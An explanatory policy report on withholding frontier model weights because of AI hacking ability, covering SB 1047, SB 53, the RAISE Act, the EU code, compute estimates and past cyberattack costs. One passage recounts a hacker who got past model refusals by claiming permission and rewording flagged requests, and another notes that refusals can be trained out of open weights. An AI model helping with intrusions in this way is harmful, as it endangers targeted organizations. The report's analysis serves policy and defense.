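# AI Hacking Capability as the Sole Reason to Withhold a Frontier Model's Weights

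## What does it mean to withhold a model's weights because it can hack?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, but they fit on a disk, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private, and customers can use these closed models only through the developer's own service. The strongest models of 2026 can search software for security flaws and write code that exploits them, so publishing such a model's weights gives that ability to anyone who downloads them. Governments, developers and security researchers disagree about whether this ability alone, leaving aside biological weapons and every other danger, is reason enough to keep the weights private.

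Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can write working attack code. The developer can publish the weights, or it can keep them and run the model as a hosted service. It can open that service to any customer, with filters that block requests for attacks, or limit it to people and organizations it has vetted, which is called gated access. Both kinds of service withhold the weights, but only gated access also keeps the public from using the model.

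In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing very expensive models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, including from cyberattacks. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

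### What the developer can still do afterwards

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch the traffic for signs of an attack, close an account, tighten a filter after someone gets around it, or switch the model off.

Anthropic has used much of this range. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the gated program for Mythos Preview, with launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says exploit-writing was "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release. Less than three months later, in June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards against hacking, and gave a small group of defenders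 Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 that same month after the US government restricted who could use it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

Control of this kind does not guarantee that the developer catches misuse. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) retells the case of a not very skilled hacker who used two hosted models to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. Across more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged one violation and the other flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren argues that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent, and he concludes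 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle. The case supports his view of the filters, but it is weaker evidence against withholding weights as a whole, because the developer of a hosted model can still close the hacker's account once someone notices the misuse.

Hosting has drawbacks for honest users too. Commey (2026) writes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the provider may see confidential prompts, access may become concentrated, and price or eligibility rules may shut people out.

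A developer permanently loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists monitoring, access control, repair of safeguards and withdrawal among the options "lost permanently" on release. A developer can ask download sites to remove the files, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can keep sharing those copies. Companies that host open models might agree to monitor their use, but nobody monitors models run on private machines. A published model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. Commey still sees some value in these refusals because they may deter casual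 users, even if they do not stop skilled ones.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai said it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The *GLM-5.3* download page now shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Downloads don't prove that people used the model, let alone misused it, but Z.ai could not recall those copies if it changed its mind. To correct a fault, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Even the "full shutdown" that SB 1047 would have required applied only to copies a developer controlled.

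The same permanence is part of what users want. AISI notes that an open-weight model gives users a base that no provider can change or retire, and that they can adapt it and run it without sending data to anyone. A hospital with its own copy would not have been affected by a suspension like that of Fable 5. For the developer, though, publication is irreversible, while withholding the weights leaves it free to publish them later.

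### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells software that 300 small water utilities use to open and close their valves remotely. Years ago, one of its programmers made a mistake in the login page that, in rare circumstances, lets a visitor in without a password. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use, though it does no harm until somebody notices it.

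An outsider notices the mistake and writes a small program, called an exploit, that triggers it reliably and takes over the valves. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was like this, whereas Mythos Preview did both well.

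At this stage the company does not know about the flaw and has no fix to offer, so the flaw is a zero-day. The entry for *zero day attack* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability. With no repair to install, the utilities can only hope that some other barrier stops the intruder.

Now a security researcher finds the same mistake and reports it. The company confirms the report, writes a corrected version of the program, called a patch, and sends it to customers. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides this work into detection, verification, coordination and patch propagation. A utility is safe only when the patch reaches its own machines. Two hundred utilities install it within a week. The other hundred are waiting for a scheduled maintenance day, and for them the flaw is now an N-day, meaning a flaw that the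 company has disclosed and fixed but that is still present on their systems.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation. It is dangerous because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the company changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that this comparison used to be slow, specialized work, which protected people who updated late. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. Mythos Preview can finish comparable work in hours.

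The same mistake in a program for sorting holiday photographs would have been a nuisance, but water supply is critical infrastructure, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined as systems whose loss would have "a debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety. At every step, an AI model could have helped the intruder search for the mistake and exploit it, or helped the company search for it, patch it and carry out the checks.

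### Why hacking needs a verdict apart from biology

In practice, hacking is combined with other reasons for withholding a model. Fable 5's safeguards cover both hacking and sensitive biological questions, and SB 1047 included both biological weapons and cyberattacks in one definition of harm. When the reasons are combined, a strong argument about pathogens can make up for a weak one about hacking.

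The clearest difference between cyber and biological threats is that people can repair software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that an automatic update can spread it over the internet. Some viruses have no comparable fix, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND similarly concluded in 2025 that biology currently favors the attacker.

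Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against applying the lesson to AI without checking that it holds. Disclosing a vulnerability gives the software's maker one definite thing to fix, whereas publishing a capable model gives everyone a means of finding many vulnerabilities, and no patch exists for that. Some equipment is also hard to fix quickly, such as the industrial control systems and medical devices that Xiao and colleagues name, which often run on fixed maintenance schedules or depend on their vendor for updates. These are close to the systems whose failure matters most.

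Attackers and defenders use the same skill. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, and that the general improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on tests of exploitation. A developer therefore cannot easily withhold a model's ability to attack software and publish the rest of the model.

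Cyberattacks are also common enough for researchers to collect statistics on them. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. There is no comparable data on engineered pandemics, so arguments about them rest on expert judgment and laboratory proxies. If open-weight models make hacking much worse, the effect should eventually appear in records of intrusions and losses.

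Those losses are mostly financial, though an attack on a hospital or a water plant can kill. SB 1047 reflects this, since a biological attack had to cause mass casualties to qualify, while a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could qualify by causing either mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Financial losses are much easier than deaths to weigh against the savings from better defense.

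All this makes a permanent ban on publication harder to defend for hacking than for biology, but a temporary ban could still be justified. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, models attacks through software flaws and finds that growing investment favors the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor attackers first and defenders later. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, agrees about the long run but calls the interim "kind of scary". Defenders may also be slow to adopt AI security tools. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of these tools, a constraint that attackers do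 not have.

### What a cyber-only case has to prove

Anyone who wants to withhold weights for hacking ability alone has to establish four things:

1. The harm is big enough. SB 1047, for example, set the bar for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at mass casualties or $500 million of damage.
2. The model makes a real contribution to that harm, by doing work on which the attack depends.
3. Publication adds something to what attackers could already do with other tools and other models. This addition is the marginal risk.
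4. The balance is still bad after software makers have patched and defenders have used the same model.

The water utilities example shows how a case for withholding can fail. If an intruder uses a published model to flood basements in 40 towns and the repairs cost $30 million, the crime is serious but the damage is far below SB 1047's threshold. If the damage is $600 million but he bought the exploit from a criminal and used the model only to polish his ransom note, the model contributed nothing that mattered. If the model wrote the exploit but a rival's downloadable model would have written it the same afternoon, withholding this one would have saved nobody. The hardest variant is one where the damage is $600 million and no other available model could have done the work, but programmers used the same weights to close a thousand similar flaws that year. The verdict then depends on how much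 damage those flaws would have caused, which nobody can observe.

Parts of the test have precedents. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure: name the threat and the attacker, establish the risk and defenses that exist without open models, look for evidence of marginal risk, assess how easily new defenses could counter it, and state the assumptions. When they applied it to automated vulnerability detection in February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for it. They made that judgment before models could write exploits as Mythos Preview does. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and both assumptions now need checking. Kapoor and colleagues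 note that their procedure does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk. The fourth condition here counts only the benefits to defense, so a case for withholding might meet all four conditions and still be outweighed by the value of open models for research, privacy or competition.

The third condition is the most disputed. Commey argues that withholding delays only attackers who have no other route to a similar capability, so the answer depends on the attacker. A state agency may steal weights or use a foreign release, while a petty criminal who can do neither gets almost the full benefit of publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common argument for publishing, that somebody else soon will. They suggest the researcher ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is useful to a legislator, whose rule binds many developers at once,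 although a California rule does not bind a laboratory in China. It is less useful to a developer whose rival has already published an equally capable model, because the field cannot recall those weights.

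## What cyber harm did SB 1047 and later laws set as the bar?

The vetoed SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher bar, leave out attacks that a person directs, and rely on disclosure instead of a ban. Signatories of the European Union's voluntary code promise not to release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The American rules apply only to models trained with an enormous amount of computation, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 probably falls far below their threshold.

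### The cyber clause, piece by piece

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm" if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and if the model either conducted the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. The bill listed three other groups of critical harm. One concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, another concerned crimes that a model commits largely on its own, and the last covered other harms of similar gravity.

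The bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and no definition of "damage". The cost of replacing wrecked pumps at a waterworks would surely have counted as damage. It is less clear whether a court would have counted a ransom payment, or the income a hospital loses while its computers are down. The dollar figure would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, starting in January 2026.

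The definition of critical infrastructure required the debilitating effect to occur "in the state", so an attack on hospitals in Ohio would not have qualified unless it crippled something in California. The wording leaves unclear whether small targets count, because intruders who shut off one town's water would debilitate the town but hardly California as a whole.

The model also had to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it. A model that breaks into a network by itself is conducting an attack. One that writes a working exploit for a human intruder is probably giving precise instructions, because an exploit spells out every step for a computer to carry out. Only pointing to a suspicious line of code, and leaving the intruder to work out how to use it, probably would not count. In either case, the model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The bill did not define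 that phrase, but "materially" suggests that improving the wording of a ransom note would not have been enough.

The clause on autonomous crime could have covered some attacks that the cyber clause missed. It had the same $500 million threshold but did not require harm to critical infrastructure, so it could have applied to a model that stole from ordinary businesses with little human supervision.

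### Public information and the earlier draft

SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a researcher had posted a working exploit for an old flaw and a model repeated it to an attacker, this exclusion would probably have protected the model's developer. It would not have done so if the model had written a new exploit for an unpublished flaw. The exclusion also covered only "information" that a model outputs, so it offered little protection to a developer whose model carried out the attack itself, even with well-known techniques.

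The exclusion for public information did not apply if the only other source was another covered model, meaning one large enough for the bill to apply. A developer therefore could not have defended its release by pointing to a rival's equally large open model. But it could have argued that anything a smaller downloadable model would produce on request was already public, because the smaller model was not a covered model.

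An earlier draft, from March 2024, had a broader test that counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). This was close to a test of marginal risk, and it applied to everything a model might do.

Lawmakers replaced the March wording in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the change with the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the March wording, the bill might not have covered the robot's maker, because a person could just as easily have picked up a knife. The bill's author had only wanted to exclude information that was easy to find online, so the committee narrowed the exclusion to that. It admitted that the new wording was imperfect, partly because the information online might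 have come from another advanced AI.

The change made it harder for a developer to defend itself in hacking cases. Suppose an attacker uses a model to write an exploit that he could have bought from a criminal for $5,000. Under the March draft, the developer could have argued that its model made little difference. That argument would have been weaker under the final text, because an ordinary person cannot reasonably obtain exploits from criminals, so the information was not public. The developer could still have argued that its model did not "materially" enable the harm, but the text did not define that word.

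### Would 250 small attacks have added up?

If a gang used a downloaded model to attack 250 water utilities, clinics and power companies over one summer, and each attack did $2 million of damage, the total would be $500 million. Together the attacks would meet the threshold, because the cyber clause covered a "series of cyberattacks". If inflation had raised the threshold by 3%, to $515 million, the gang would have needed 258 attacks.

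California's Attorney General would have had to prove several other things, and each could have brought the total down:

- **The targets were critical infrastructure.** If 40 of the victims were restaurants and shops, $80 million drops out.
- **The model conducted the attacks or gave precise instructions.** If the gang got into 60 of the networks with stolen passwords and no help from the model, $120 million drops out.
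- **The information was not already public.** If the model only repeated exploit code that anyone could find online in 50 of the attacks, $100 million drops out.
- **The attacks formed a series.** One gang following one plan fits the word easily. If 250 strangers had each downloaded the same weights and attacked one target, the answer would be much less certain. The June draft referred to "multiple related incidents", but the final text has no such phrase and does not define "series".
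- **The model was a covered model.** If it was too cheap to train, the bill did not apply at all.

This count would be made after the attacks, but a developer deciding whether to publish the weights would have had to predict them. The bill specified the size of the harm but not its probability, so it did not settle whether a 1% chance of such attacks was acceptable.

### The ban on release

Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place. A separate clause barred the developer from making the model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Publishing weights makes a model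 available to the public, so the ban covered open-weight releases.

A developer could have taken every reasonable precaution and still have had to withhold the weights, because the ban depended on the danger that remained. The reasonable care requirement concerned the developer's conduct, which a court could judge by looking at the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had tested the model.

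The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". In negligence cases, American courts often weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of avoiding the harm. If a court had applied this test to the bill, a developer could have argued that the risk of releasing a model's weights was reasonable because defenders would use the model to fix flaws. The bill gave no guidance on how much weight to give the benefits of publication.

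A model could have met the bill's standard as a hosted service but not as a download, because filters and monitoring work as safeguards only while the developer hosts the model. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which is difficult when the model runs on a computer the developer doesn't control.

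The March draft of SB 1047 told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this only required them to try their best, and rewrote it as a prohibition. The committee's version applied if a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, but the final version applied if it "will cause or materially enable" one, which would have been harder for the state to prove.

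Fine-tuned copies were a particular problem for open models because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, which means training them further on new data. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became responsible for the result as its new developer. Below that level, the original developer could remain responsible for other people's changes to its model.

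The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee so much. It cited OpenAI guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked estimate. An outsider could therefore change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the effort of training it.

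The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The June version did not have this condition, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill would have excluded a copy whose refusals somebody had removed for a few hundred dollars. The original developer would still have faced legal risk, because its safety plan had to address later modifications and a court could have treated easily removable safeguards as part of the risk of releasing the original model.

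If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages or an injunction.

### Would GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have been covered?

Until 2027, SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions) and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill in June 2024 and estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of the threshold number of operations to train.

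A common rule of thumb estimates the number of computing operations in pre-training, the main stage of training, as six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the estimate.

Z.ai trained GLM-5, an earlier member of the GLM-5.3 family, on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 40 billion active parameters for it. The estimate is therefore:

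6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations

That estimate is about a fifteenth of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists 40 billion active parameters for it too. The estimate would be too low if Z.ai trained the GLM-5.2 base model more than GLM-5, and it leaves out post-training, for which the model's download page gives no figure. But this additional training would have to exceed 13 times GLM-5's whole pre-training run for the total to reach the threshold.

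The cost was probably too low as well. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, pre-training GLM-5 would cost about $12 million, while 10^26 operations would cost about $174 million. These estimates are illustrative and exclude failed runs and post-training, but the gap is large. GLM-5.3 would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but the number of training tokens is harder to establish. Moonshot trained the previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If it used the same number for K3, pre-training took about 10^25 operations. If it used as many as Z.ai did for GLM-5, pre-training took about 1.8 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2.

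Post-training makes the K3 estimate less certain. genaiassembling writes in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then combined their abilities in one model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) during training and evaluation. All this could have taken a lot of computation, and SB 1047 did not specify whether work on teacher models counted. K3 probably fell outside the bill too, but this is less certain than it is for GLM-5.3.

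The Assembly committee wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations, below the bill's computing threshold, might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The bill therefore required California's Government Operations Agency to update the threshold by January 2027 and every year after. But only the legislature could change the $100 million cost requirement, so a capable model that cost less than that to train would have remained outside the bill even if the agency had cut the computing threshold to 10^25.

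The March draft might have handled such models better. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lawmakers had dropped this provision by June. A performance test is harder to apply before training begins, because the developer does not yet know what its model will be able to do, but it would have covered models that achieved the same abilities with less computation.

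### Why the governor vetoed it

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

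None of these objections concerned the $500 million figure. GLM-5.3 supports his point about the danger of smaller models. Its developer considered its hacking ability serious enough to delay publication, although training it probably used less than a tenth of the computation required for a model to be covered by SB 1047. But this criticism is a reason to change which models a law covers, and does not show that a ban on dangerous releases is wrong.

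Newsom then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 still kept the 10^26 threshold, but it dropped the $100 million training cost threshold and applied its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

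### What the later rules cover

| | Cyber harm that counts | Attacks that a person directs | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, from one attack or a series on critical infrastructure | Count if the model gave precise instructions | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident | Do not count | No general ban |
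| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Do not count | No ban on safety grounds |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, with no dollar figure | Count | Signatories promise to hold back a model with unacceptable risks |

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal asks a model for an exploit and then runs the attack himself, the damage does not count, however large, but it might if he tells the model to break into a list of companies and leaves it alone all night. SB 53 does not require the target to be critical infrastructure, so in this one respect it is broader than SB 1047's cyber clause.

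Under SB 53, a model can pose a catastrophic risk if it gives a person "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, even though a human does the rest. The law does not give expert help with hacking the same status. It therefore leaves out much of the danger from open weights, where the obvious case is a human attacker who downloads a model and directs it.

The gang with 250 targets shows how much the bar moved. Its $500 million of damage is half of what SB 53 requires. The damage also has to come from a single incident, and a summer of separate attacks probably doesn't count as one. The attacks would probably be disqualified anyway because the gang directed them.

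SB 53 closes the gap that smaller models left in SB 1047's public-information exclusion. Information now counts as public only if it is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model of any size, so a developer cannot cite a small open model as the public source. The law also counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the 10^26 threshold, so heavy post-training can help push a model over it, but the estimates above suggest that GLM-5.3 still falls short. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need further legislation.

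Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If a company promised in its framework never to publish the weights of a model with a certain level of hacking ability, publishing them would break the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

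New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. The original act also had a $100 million training-cost test, which the final version removed to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

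New York forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, but the law does not require the state to approve the model's safety. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. One that violates the safety provisions, such as by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

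The European rules come closest to SB 1047's ban. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists cyber offense among the risks that signatories must always assess. The description covers human-directed attacks, since it includes making attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out, for example by automating vulnerability discovery and exploit writing.

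The code has no equivalent of the $500 million figure. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, and the possible measures include keeping the model off the market. A developer can therefore act on test results without predicting damage in dollars, but two companies could accept different levels of risk.

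Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's obligations and show compliance in some other way. The Act also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the estimates above, Kimi K3 is close to or over the European threshold. GLM-5's pre-training falls somewhat below it, so a moderate amount of extra training could have put GLM-5.3 over. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges its capabilities comparable, so European regulators can cover capable models trained with less compute, which California's regulators cannot.

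## How often have cyberattacks crossed that bar without AI?

Since 2017, three attacks on critical infrastructure have probably caused more than $500 million of damage each: WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion, but a car factory may not count as critical infrastructure. AI played no known part in any of these four attacks. No cyberattack has clearly caused mass casualties.

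These verdicts use SB 1047's dollar figure and its idea of critical infrastructure. They omit its requirements that the harm reach California and that an AI model contribute to it, since none of the older cases would meet the AI requirement.

### What the largest attacks cost

Russia's military released NotPetya in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to CNN (2018), but said only that the damage ran to billions of dollars. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) puts the damage at over $10 billion. An estimate of that size comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to Wired, but the calculation behind it is not public.

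The losses that companies reported themselves are more certain. Wired listed six large victims that lost about $2.3 billion in total. Some of them made biscuits and cleaning products, but the drugmaker Merck and the transport companies FedEx and Maersk together lost almost $1.6 billion. That is three times the bar without counting losses in Ukraine, where the victims included banks and government offices. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, which is more plausible as a share of infected computers than of financial losses.

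WannaCry had struck a month earlier, locking files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US government blamed North Korea, and Fortune (2017) reported that a White House adviser wrote that the attack "cost billions". Other estimates ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Britain's health department put the cost to the National Health Service, the best-documented infrastructure victim, at £92 million (about $120 million), which is only a quarter of the bar. The infrastructure total also depends on losses at banks, railways and telephone companies, which the global estimates do not list separately.

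The cost of the Change Healthcare attack is easier to estimate. In February 2024 a criminal group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, used stolen credentials to log in through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. The group spent nine days in the network before locking the company's systems. Pharmacies could not check insurance, and hospitals could not get paid. The parent company, UnitedHealth, reported costs of about $3.1 billion for 2024, which excludes most of the hospitals' and pharmacies' losses.

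The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British nonprofit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, put the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). Production stopped for about five weeks, and the centre estimated that the carmaker's British factories lost £108 million a week. That makes £540 million, or roughly $710 million, before any losses at suppliers or during the slow restart. The centre relied on public data and industry contacts, had no confirmed figures from inside the company, assumed that full production would return in early January 2026, and left out losses abroad. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose criminal group.

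The Colonial Pipeline attack, though famous, may have fallen short of the bar. In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the business network of the company, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, part of which the US government recovered. The wider loss has no accepted figure. An extra 10 cents a gallon for two weeks, on 125 million gallons a day, would have cost drivers $175 million, but much of that would have been a gain for fuel sellers.

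The cost of the 2026 attacks is harder to estimate. In July, hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. One hundred attacks would have to average $5 million each to total $500 million, which seems unlikely for utilities that mostly kept running. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a breach of the Canvas education platform. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings confirmed about 18,400.

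| Attack | Attacker | Best estimate of the loss | Over $500 million, on critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Russian state hackers | No accepted total; outages lasted hours | Infrastructure, but almost certainly below |
| WannaCry, 2017 (hospitals, banks and others) | North Korea | "Billions", quoted by Fortune; other estimates start in the hundreds of millions | Probably |
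| NotPetya, 2017 (Ukraine, then global companies) | Russian military | Over $10 billion, per Withers; six companies reported $2.3 billion | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | $4.4 million ransom; wider loss unsettled | Infrastructure, but probably below |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | ALPHV, a criminal group | About $3.1 billion, by its parent's accounts | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminals, by most accounts | £1.6–2.1 billion, modeled by the Cyber Monitoring Centre | Above the sum, but doubtful as infrastructure |
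| US water systems, July 2026 | Uncertain; Iran-linked groups suspected | No established total | Infrastructure, but probably below |

The table is incomplete. In June 2024, for example, criminals disabled CDK Global, whose software runs thousands of North American car dealerships. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the dealers lost about $1 billion. Dealerships are even less likely than car factories to qualify as critical infrastructure.

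### Why a few attacks cost billions

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human direction. The attackers did not have to choose most of their victims, and in NotPetya's case they probably did not intend to hit many of them. Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. An anonymous group published the exploit in April 2017, and both worms appeared within 11 weeks.

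This leak is the strongest evidence in the record for withholding a dangerous tool. Someone published an attack capability that nobody could take back, and two of the costliest cyberattacks in history used it. But Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, so the damage also depended on how many organizations hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter patched ones.

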